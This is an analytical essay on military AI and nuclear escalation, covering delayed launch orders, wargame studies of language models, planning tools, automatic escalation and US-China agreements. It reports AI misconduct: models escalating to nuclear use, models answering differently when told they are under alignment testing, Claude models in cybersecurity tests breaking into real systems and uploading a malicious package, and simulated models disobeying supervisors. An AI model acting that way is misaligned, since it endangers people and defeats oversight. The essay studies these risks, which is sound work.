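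The president would order a response that submarines, bombers and any surviving land-based missiles would carry out a few hours later. The president could cancel the order if no warheads arrived, but the forces would still carry it out if warheads arrived and killed the president. The president could still launch at once if the evidence was certain.

Falcone and colleagues support the idea because they expect machine learning to make warnings harder to check. By their account, a land-based missile strike would arrive in about 30 minutes and an American launch takes at least five, which leaves at most 25 minutes to detect and assess the attack, reach the president and decide. They cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive a first strike, so waiting would not disarm the country.

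The main risk is that the president orders a delayed response to a false warning and then cannot cancel it. Winnefeld considers this extremely unlikely, because the president or the whole command network would have to be lost by coincidence within a few hours. If the chance of such a loss were one in 100,000 after each mistaken order, he would be right to worry more about hasty launches. But one enemy could cause both failures by faking a warning on several systems and then cutting communications. Falcone and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but reply that the delay would allow time to find another channel, since a false attack would have destroyed nothing.

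The Soviet practice of waiting for confirmed nuclear explosions guarded against that danger but assumed heavy losses. According to Podvig, one Soviet document estimated that only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. An American delayed order could include the same condition, so that silence from the president alone would not start the launch. The sensors that detect explosions, and their links to the submarines and missile crews, would then have to survive the attack.

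## What AI models do in simulated crises, and how people use their advice

Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries follow rules that engineers wrote, but a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, learns its behavior from data. No written rules show what it would recommend in a crisis, so researchers put models into simulated crises and record their choices. Armed forces already use these models to sort intelligence and draft plans. Although few people propose letting a model run a war, a tendency to recommend force could influence the people who decide.

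### Payne's nuclear tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games. Every turn, each side assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale the models did not see: 125 for signalling with nuclear forces, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for threatening a strategic nuclear strike and 1,000 for full nuclear war.

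At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 simulated games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear threats and strikes. The models could choose from eight concessions, but none ever chose one, even when it was losing.

Twelve of the 21 games had a deadline, which affected GPT-5.2 far more than Claude. The median score of GPT-5.2's most forceful action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's median stayed around 850 in both conditions. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one.

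Several features of the game make this weak evidence about real crises. Each deadline came with its own scenario, such as a regime fighting to survive, so the stakes changed along with the time limit. Actions on the last turn also had no consequences, whereas a real government would have to expect a reply. In one game, GPT-5.2 mostly held back for 18 turns and then ordered a broad nuclear strike on the final one. The rules also gave territory to whichever side chose the more forceful action, so models may have escalated simply because that was how to win.

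In one scenario, an alliance's members might defect if their leader backed down. When GPT-5.2 played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats in the same scenario within 16 turns. The alliance games had no deadline, so they cannot show how time pressure affects a leader who is defending allies. The allies also existed only in the scenario text, so neither player could consult another government or had to wait for one.

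Three games ended in full nuclear war, and all three had a deadline. In one, Gemini chose full nuclear war. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser action, but a rule that simulates accidents raised it to the maximum. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the game ended immediately after the accident, so neither side could respond to the news that the escalation was unintended.

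### Experiments that found less escalation, or found it could be reduced

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. The researchers, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, gave eight models 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 percent of the time, although nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 percent of the answers.

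GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. The results differ partly because a game offers many chances to use a nuclear weapon. A model with a 2 percent chance of using one at each decision would do so at least once in about a third of 22-turn games and a fifth of 11-turn games, the average lengths without and with a deadline. In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in all of its deadline games. Repeated chances could explain the 17 percent but not the use in every deadline game, which presumably owes more to the scoring, the last turn and the desperate stories.

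The worry about escalation goes back to a 2024 experiment by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, in which five models of the time each ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. All five escalated early on, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with a small model that had little safety training. Making its answers less random cut the average escalation score by 48 percent, and asking it to consider de-escalation before each move cut the score by 57 percent. Giving it a 50-word summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8 percent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, and a model that avoids escalation might also give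 up a town too readily.

Unlike these studies, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with people. In the study, 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president on a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and three OpenAI models played the same scenario. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9, so the more capable models resembled the experts less. All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose more often to let an AI weapon select targets. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices, which is a reason to doubt that a model can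 imitate a particular leader.

### How much the wording matters

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they would be to start a war to change another government's policy. Half of the 12,800 questions began with an extra sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. This sentence lowered every model's average willingness score. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models when the sentence was absent, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 when it was included.

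In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in 3,604 games about American pressure to acquire Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. Stressing international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its usual level.

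| Change to the question | Effect | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Announcing a test of alignment | Average willingness to start a war fell from 20.7 to 7.3 out of 100 | Chupilkin |
| Asking for thoughts on de-escalation first | Average escalation score fell from 6.4 to 2.8 | Elbaum and Panter |
| Advising North Korea instead of the United States | Nuclear threats or use rose from 10% to 31% of answers | Jensen and colleagues |
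| Adding that the state's survival is at risk and a strategic nuclear strike is possible | Nuclear threats or use rose significantly for three of eight models, by up to 8.3 percentage points | Jensen and colleagues |

Some of these changes may be reasonable, because North Korea and the United States have different forces and doctrines, and good advice for one may be bad for the other. But telling a model that it is being tested changes nothing about the war, so it shouldn't change the advice. If an ally mentions the test when it evaluates a model, it may learn mainly how the model behaves when told of a test. The ally should also run the same cases without mentioning a test and compare the answers. A fixed rule does not have this problem, because its inputs don't include an announcement of a test.

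*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Korean and American staff officers who put the same question to the same model in their own languages could therefore get different advice.

Even the same question in the same language often produces different answers. In the study by Jensen and colleagues, all five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation questions, although only the order of the options changed. On 24 percent of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. An officer who asks once cannot know whether another run would give a different answer. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but consistent answers are not necessarily restrained. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent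 answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of those answers.

The results also depend on which options the models are given. The benchmark did not include options to consult allies, send a private signal or ask for more information, although these make up much of what an alliance does in a crisis. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models picked it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

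### An AI Russia against NATO officers

In November 2025, the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran the experiment closest to a NATO crisis (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). ChatGPT played Russia, and 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from member states played NATO. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform had anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort. The game covered about 24 hours in five turns.

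ChatGPT kept up the pressure but stayed below open conflict and never made a nuclear threat. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT sent armed coast guard ships to block the way, protested at the United Nations, stopped Arctic oil exports and staged footage that showed Norway as the aggressor. The response split the NATO side between those who wanted to keep pushing and those who feared losing the public argument. Some participants said the speed of the replies put them under constant pressure.

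Specialists on Russia found the model's tactics recognisable but its behaviour too calm. They expected more bluffing, more anger at humiliation and some theatrical nuclear talk. This is partly because the organisers' instructions penalised escalation, whereas Payne's scoring rewarded it. In both cases the models did roughly what the incentives encouraged, so it makes sense to check the incentives first when reading such results.

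Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between models provide data on models, not on how people would act. They suspect that models escalate because the literature they learned from contains much more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat or ending a war. Governments also exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons in public, and express their doubts in private meetings that never reach the training data. This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Human players can escalate too, as they did at the end of Proud Prophet in 1983.

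The experiments are useful for comparing models, but they cannot predict what Moscow or Washington would do, and none of them tested the current leading models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra. GLM-4.7 recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 23 percent of its escalation answers and ERNIE 4.5 in 8 percent, so two allies that bought different models could bring conflicting advice to the same meeting. The allies could run both models on the same scenarios before a crisis to find out where the advice differs.

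### What people do with the advice

AI advice speeds up a decision only if people don't spend the time it saves on checking it. Chivvis and Kavanagh (2024), in *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis*, describe an exercise in which technology and regional experts worked through a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that proposed military options and explained the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know how it worked and why it made its recommendations, and to compare its advice with that of the people in the room. The assistant therefore gave them one more opinion to weigh. The discussion also raised the opposite danger, that a group might trust the assistant so much that nobody would challenge it. The exercise did not compare decision times with and without AI, so it suggests how AI could slow a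 decision but does not show that it usually does.

People who know a little about AI may be more likely to rely on it too much than people who know nothing about it. In an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Overreliance appeared among people with some knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, but a one-day course could plausibly leave ministers and duty officers with the level of knowledge at which people trust AI most.

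People also behave differently depending on how much authority the AI has. In two large simulations reported by VCU, an American university, a researcher named Whyte gave military and policy professionals no AI, AI as an aid, or AI with the power to decide. When the AI was in charge, the participants hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence. When it was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as they would have without it. Handing a decision to a machine may therefore slow down the people who have to deal with the result, even if it speeds up the decision itself.

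People also judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In *Algorithms and Influence*, Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022) studied how AI affects decisions in military crises. The Cato Institute summarises survey experiments with American national security practitioners in which either side's use of AI significantly affected decisions. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by the same two researchers in which participants were more willing to retaliate when an adversary's AI-enabled weapon had accidentally killed Americans than when only a human operator was involved. If Russian officials react the same way, an automated battery that kills a pilot by mistake could cause a worse crisis than an officer who makes the same mistake.

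### Planning tools and the time they save

AI tools most clearly save time in writing. An account from the Modern War Institute describes an American brigade staff in the twelfth hour of planning a defence. An officer explained the plan aloud for 20 minutes, and half an hour later an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the order. Even an instant draft would not have shortened the hours the staff had already spent working out the plan.

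Software can generate more options than an officer can read quickly. According to an enthusiastic commentary, RealClearWire's *The Machines Are Here* (2025), software in a US Air Force trial called DASH 2 recommended which weapons to use against which targets 16 times faster than people did. Two companies' tools produced more than 6,000 solutions for 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. At half a minute per solution, reading 300 would take two and a half hours. The software ranked the solutions, so an officer could read only the top three. But according to the commentary, about 70 percent of one algorithm's solutions were valid. If each of the top three independently had a 70 percent chance of being valid, all three would be valid about 34 percent of the time. A fixed rule could reject impossible solutions, such as firing a missile at a target beyond its range, before anybody reads them.

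According to the commentary, error rates were comparable to people's, and one change to the algorithm could have raised validity to 90 percent. Breaking Defense (2026), however, reports that none of the six AI tools in an Air Force experiment was ready for planning staffs, and that generating options is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If all 13 took equally long, doing one of them instantly would shorten the work by less than 8 percent. Colonel Ryan Bell, the commander of an American airborne brigade, said that language models do not really understand three-dimensional space and so are not good at developing courses of action, according to Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026).

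NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway held its first wargame with AI, Frontlines of Rasputitsa, on 28 November 2025 to test how well people and language models could work together, according to the centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025). A separate evaluation of the planning tool Onebrief used unclassified scenarios to identify what the alliance needs to plan faster, according to the NATO Innovation Hub. NATO Allied Command Transformation reports that a small team at another training centre tried out an AI agent during the exercise LOYAL LEDA 2026, and that the centre plans to use AI to generate material for the 2027 exercise. Sweden and Norway tested an AI adviser in a joint planning exercise in 2025 to study how it affected the planning process and the participants, according to the Swedish Defence University's *AI tested in military operational planning exercise* (2025).

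These trials cover planning and training, where staff usually have hours or days. They can show whether AI helps prepare options before a crisis, which is probably its best use. They provide little evidence about an officer who has two minutes to approve a shot and would have no time to question the advice.

### Telling a model which rules apply

A military system must distinguish between an exercise, a peacetime patrol and war, because each has different rules of engagement. Four incidents in 2026 show how a learned model can get this kind of distinction wrong. Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). During cybersecurity tests, testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems.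 One uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

A model that controlled weapons could make the same mistake if someone left it on exercise settings when real aircraft appeared. But if it were trained to distrust its instructions, an enemy could plant evidence that a war had begun and get it to abandon its peacetime rules. Models may also ignore correct instructions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes simulations in which models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes. A rule in a prompt influences what a model does but does not physically prevent it from doing anything.

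The limit therefore has to be outside the model. During an exercise, a switch could disconnect the launchers whatever the software recommended. In peacetime, separate software could check each proposed shot against the written rules and block any that broke them. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a related combination of rule-based software and learned models for South Korean planning.

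Fixed rules can also produce false warnings, as the American warning computers did in 1979. But engineers can work out the worst that a fixed rule could do if it were set wrongly. At worst, a border battery limited to 12 interceptors might fire all 12 at harmless aircraft. Nobody can work out the worst case for a learned model with network access, because it may find actions that its designers never considered, as the model that uploaded the malicious package did.

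## Stopping escalation when both sides respond automatically

A border battery that wrongly fires all 12 of its interceptors does limited damage by itself, but the owner of whatever it hits may have automatic defences too. Suppose the battery shoots down a Russian reconnaissance drone that has strayed across the border. A nearby Russian unit has a standing rule to protect its drones, so its equipment automatically jams the radar that guided the shot. The allied software classifies jamming as preparation for an attack and fires a missile at the jammer, on Russian soil. Each rule looked defensive to the people who approved it, and every machine has worked as designed. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, because one side's deliberate action seems more serious to the other side than it was meant to be.

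### How small overreactions multiply

Two imaginary armies, Red and Blue, show how such an exchange can grow. Red answers every hostile act at 1.2 times its strength and Blue at 1.1 times. Neither wants a bigger fight, but Red's software may fire a little extra in case some missiles miss, and Blue's may overestimate by a tenth the damage Blue has suffered. Each full exchange, with one reply from each side, multiplies the strength by 1.2 × 1.1, or 1.32. Ten exchanges multiply it by 1.32¹⁰, or about 16.

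In this calculation, ten exchanges reach the same strength whether they take ten minutes or ten days, but people have much less time to stop the faster ones. The table assumes that people need an hour to notice the exchanges, agree to end them and switch the systems off.

| Time for one full exchange | Full exchanges within the hour | Strength after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | Unchanged |
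| 30 minutes | 2 | 1.7 times |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 16 times |
| 1 minute | 60 | About 17 million times |

In the last row, both armies would run out of weapons long before the hour ended. If Red had 1,000 missiles and began by firing one, it would use them all in about twenty minutes.

A fast exchange can also die out quickly. If Red answered each attack at 1.2 times its strength and Blue replied at half strength, each full exchange would multiply the strength by 0.6, and after ten exchanges less than 1 percent would be left. Blue could do this without Red's agreement. As long as Red keeps answering at 1.2, the exchange shrinks whenever Blue replies at less than 1/1.2, or about 0.83, times the provocation. But a reply just below that level achieves little. At 0.8, each exchange multiplies the strength by 0.96, and Red's attacks would add up to 25 times the strength of the first before fading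 out.

Real force doesn't fit on a single scale. One missile may destroy an empty radar and an identical one may kill six soldiers, and no government would treat the two alike. Armies also change how they reply as a fight goes on. Even so, the model gives people who write response rules two things to check: how strong their reply will look to the other side, and how that side is likely to respond. The response is harder to predict when it comes from a learned model than when it comes from a fixed rule. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and concluded that they don't know where the escalation comes from.

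### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

Writers on military AI call the result they fear a "flash war", one of the risks that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reviews. The name recalls the "flash crash" on the US stock market on 6 May 2010. That afternoon a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster.

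Between 2.32 and 2.45 p.m. the fund sold about 35,000 contracts, according to the regulators' findings in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. At 28 seconds past 2.45, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to rise, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2.51.

A five-second pause is too short for anyone to work out what has gone wrong. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, explains that the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, and credits it with the recovery. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but slides from the SEC (2010), one of the regulators, also show the rebound starting at the pause. The timing is evidence that the pause helped, but not proof, because prices had by then fallen far enough to attract some buyers anyway.

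The pause applied only to the futures contract. At about the same time, buyers disappeared for many individual shares, and a few shares changed hands for a penny. The following month, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the SEC approved a rule requiring every US exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. A military pause would need to be equally broad, because a battery that holds its fire achieves little if allied software elsewhere is still answering the same incident with jamming or a cyber attack.

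The comparison fails because exchanges and regulators can order traders to pause, but no one has that authority over NATO and Russia. SACEUR could halt the systems under his command, but not those under national control, and even a complete halt would stop only one side. In markets, low prices also attract buyers, which slows the fall, whereas soldiers' deaths create pressure to retaliate. And the exchanges cancelled thousands of the most absurd trades afterwards, but military strikes can't be reversed.

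### Speed and damage

In 2020 the American research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, an exploratory study by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues built around a war game with AI and autonomous systems. In the game, the speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also raised or lowered the autonomy of their forces to signal resolve. Giving machines more decisions to show resolve is dangerous because it leaves a side less time to change its mind. According to the study, machines are also likely to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate.

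The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, reached a more reassuring conclusion in a study funded by NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist. *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (Kunertova, 2026) describes a workshop where experts considered a fast, lethal attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones. They mostly wanted to begin with diplomacy and electronic warfare, often together. Conventional strikes, cyber operations and weapons such as lasers came next, and they saw sanctions as too slow for an immediate response. They ranked a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics as by far the most escalatory option and thought its use over NATO territory unacceptable.

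The use of AI in the attack did not by itself make the experts want a stronger response. They cared about the target, the physical damage and whether anyone had died, and they found enemy troops nearby more alarming than a swarm of drones. Kunertova cites an earlier wargame study by Lin-Greenberg that supports this, finding that attacks on large drones were less likely to lead to escalation than attacks on crewed aircraft. RAND's game suggested that crewed forces may also deter better, presumably for the same reason.

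These findings conflict less than they seem to because, in terms of the model, the workshop was about how strongly people reply, while the game shows what can happen when replies come too quickly for people to adjust them. Kunertova herself thinks that the speed and opacity of AI raise the risk of inadvertent escalation. One of her future scenarios includes flash wars. She considers it less likely than a future of manageable risks, but more dangerous.

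Both kinds of evidence have limits. The experts at the workshop knew what had attacked them and had time to discuss it, but a minister who learns of forty exchanges in the past half hour may not know who started them or whether anyone is dead. A single game cannot show how often speed would cause trouble, and its players may have used autonomy more freely than a real government would. The workshop's result is the better guide to designing a rule, because the designer can choose what the machine is allowed to hit. Leaders are freer to let the matter drop if an automatic exchange destroys only drones than if it kills a radar crew.

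### Limits and pauses

The simplest way to limit escalation is to let automated systems fire only at incoming threats. In the opening example, the conflict escalated when the allied software fired into Russia. If the battery had kept shooting only at drones inside allied airspace, Russia would have lost drones but would have had no new attack to answer. A weaker response can also give both sides a chance to stop. When South and North Korean forces exchanged warning shots in the Yellow Sea in October 2022, nobody was hit and the shooting went no further.

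Capping the size of each automatic reply limits how far an exchange escalates, while capping the total can end it. Suppose Red starts with an attack of strength 1 and Blue caps each of its automatic replies at 3. The exchange stops growing after a few rounds but can continue indefinitely, with Blue attacking at 3 and Red at 3.6. If Blue instead caps the total at 12, its systems reach that limit during their sixth reply and stop. Red answers once more and then has nothing left to respond to. The limit of 12 interceptors in the draft border rule would have this effect if Red were responding to the interceptors. Blue has to survive Red's last attack, which is a good reason to set a cap that takes effect while the attacks are still small.

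A compulsory pause would require the machine to stop after a set number of replies and wait for a person. If Red and Blue reply at their original rates and the pause comes after four exchanges, the person would face a crisis three times as large as the first incident instead of sixteen times. The pause would have to last much longer than five seconds, because an officer needs minutes to check whether the first track was real, and a government may need hours.

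Red may not pause when Blue does, and could even plan an attack around a pause it knew about. Blue can reduce this danger by pausing only the responses that reach outside its own airspace while its defences keep intercepting incoming attacks. Some risk remains, because a Russian launcher that Blue leaves alone during a ten-minute pause may fire again. Whether Blue can accept that risk depends on how much its defences can stop and, as with a phased response, on whether enough of its forces would survive to act later.

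### Keeping nuclear forces separate

No automatic exchange between conventional forces should be able to raise the readiness of nuclear forces. The two could be linked by a cable, a warning message that software passes on, or a missile that hits a command post serving both. An alliance can remove the first two links by requiring a person to carry messages from one network to the other. It can address the third by taking every command post that might control nuclear weapons off the list of automatic targets, although it may not know all of them.

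Separating the networks doesn't remove AI from the decision altogether. Another RAND paper points out that an AI with no connection to nuclear launchers could still advise people on escalation, and models' advice in simulated crises has varied with small changes in wording. The paper also describes Status-6, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone that would find its own way around defences because underwater communication is difficult. At perhaps 100 km/h, it would take about two days to travel 5,000 km. Even if a person ordered the launch, they might be unable to recall the weapon for most of that time.

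### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have gone furthest in discussing such limits, but some of their leaders' reported agreements exist only in spoken remarks. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and Chinese leader Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* reports that the White House published this and that China's summary of the meeting repeated it.

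Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an agreement to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), contains the same two points. Xinhua adds that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". In mid-November they were still negotiating it, and the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about what it should cover, according to Kommersant's *SCMP*, which summarizes a South China Morning Post report.

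The day after President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement Bessent described. China's account said only that the two countries should keep AI under human control and didn't mention limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes.

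| Date | Commitment | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A military memorandum on crisis communication | China's written list; under negotiation in mid-November |
| November 2026 | AI remains under human control | China's written account |
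| November 2026 | People take part in military decisions that AI makes | Bessent's spoken account |

None of these is a treaty, and the written nuclear statement does not cover the conventional exchanges in which machine speed matters most. Bessent's version would cover them, but his two phrasings would have very different effects. If people must take part in "any" military decision, a ship's gun that fires at a missile automatically would break the rule. He also said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", which an officer could satisfy by approving an operation in the morning and letting machines choose every reply for the rest of the day.

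For NATO, the larger gap is with Russia. Vladimir Putin, Trump and Xi reaffirmed in Shenzhen that nuclear war should never be fought, but they announced no plans for arms control talks (The Standard, *Trump's personalized diplomacy hits its limits with 3-way summit*, 2026).

### Hotlines and incident channels

A hotline between leaders is too slow to stop an exchange that takes a minute per round. It can help with the slower crisis that follows if someone answers and the other side believes what it hears. Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two governments agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In the 1983 war game Proud Prophet, both sides used their hotline, but neither believed the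 other.

The planned incident channel would cover narrower, more technical matters. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. In the same article, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

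A government could also abuse such a channel by calling every attack an accident. Kunertova advises NATO not to move its red lines when an adversary claims a malfunction or a loss of control. The allies could ask for information that would help them whether or not the incident was an accident. If Russia reported that it had lost control of twenty drones and gave their positions, routes and radio frequencies, the allies could shoot them down or steer them away more easily. They would intercept the drones even if they doubted the report, and could check it before deciding whether to retaliate. A report without such details, or one that arrived after the drones had hit something, would deserve much less trust.

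### Checking whether the other side keeps to a limit

Neither Washington nor Beijing has said how it would monitor the November understanding or what counts as a major action, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Even the older and easier verification of nuclear arsenals has lapsed. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026, as National Herald's *Trump-Xi-Putin summit ends with little beyond photo ops and broad pledges* notes. Its inspectors could count missiles and warheads but could not verify software settings, which a crew can change after the inspectors leave.

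Response times can provide some evidence that a side has broken a requirement for human approval, but they can't confirm that it has complied. If a battery fires two seconds after a new target appears, nobody can have studied that target and approved the shot. If it fires after thirty seconds, an officer may have reviewed the target, or the software may have been programmed to wait.

Sealed records could help after an incident. Before a crisis, each side would deposit a digital fingerprint of its automated response rule with a neutral state. If one side's battery fired and that side called it an accident, it could disclose the rule, and anyone could check that it matched the fingerprint. A match would show that nobody had rewritten the rule afterwards to support that claim, but it would not prove that the battery had been running the rule.

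Physical limits are easier to verify than software limits. A launcher with a range of 40 km that stands 50 km behind the border cannot hit anything on the other side, whatever its software does. Satellites can photograph it, and moving it forward takes time and may be visible. This leaves a 10 km strip along the border that the launcher cannot protect, though the allies could cover towns there with guns that reach only a couple of kilometres. Loading a launcher with 12 missiles instead of 48 also limits an automatic exchange more convincingly than a software limit would, although hidden reloads would weaken the assurance.

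An alliance can inspect its own members much more closely than it can Russia. Allies that replay identical inputs on one another's machines could also compare how strongly each machine responds. If one ally's battery responded at half the strength of the attack and another's at one and a half times, the second could start an exchange that the first was designed to avoid, and Russian officers might not know or care which ally's battery had fired.
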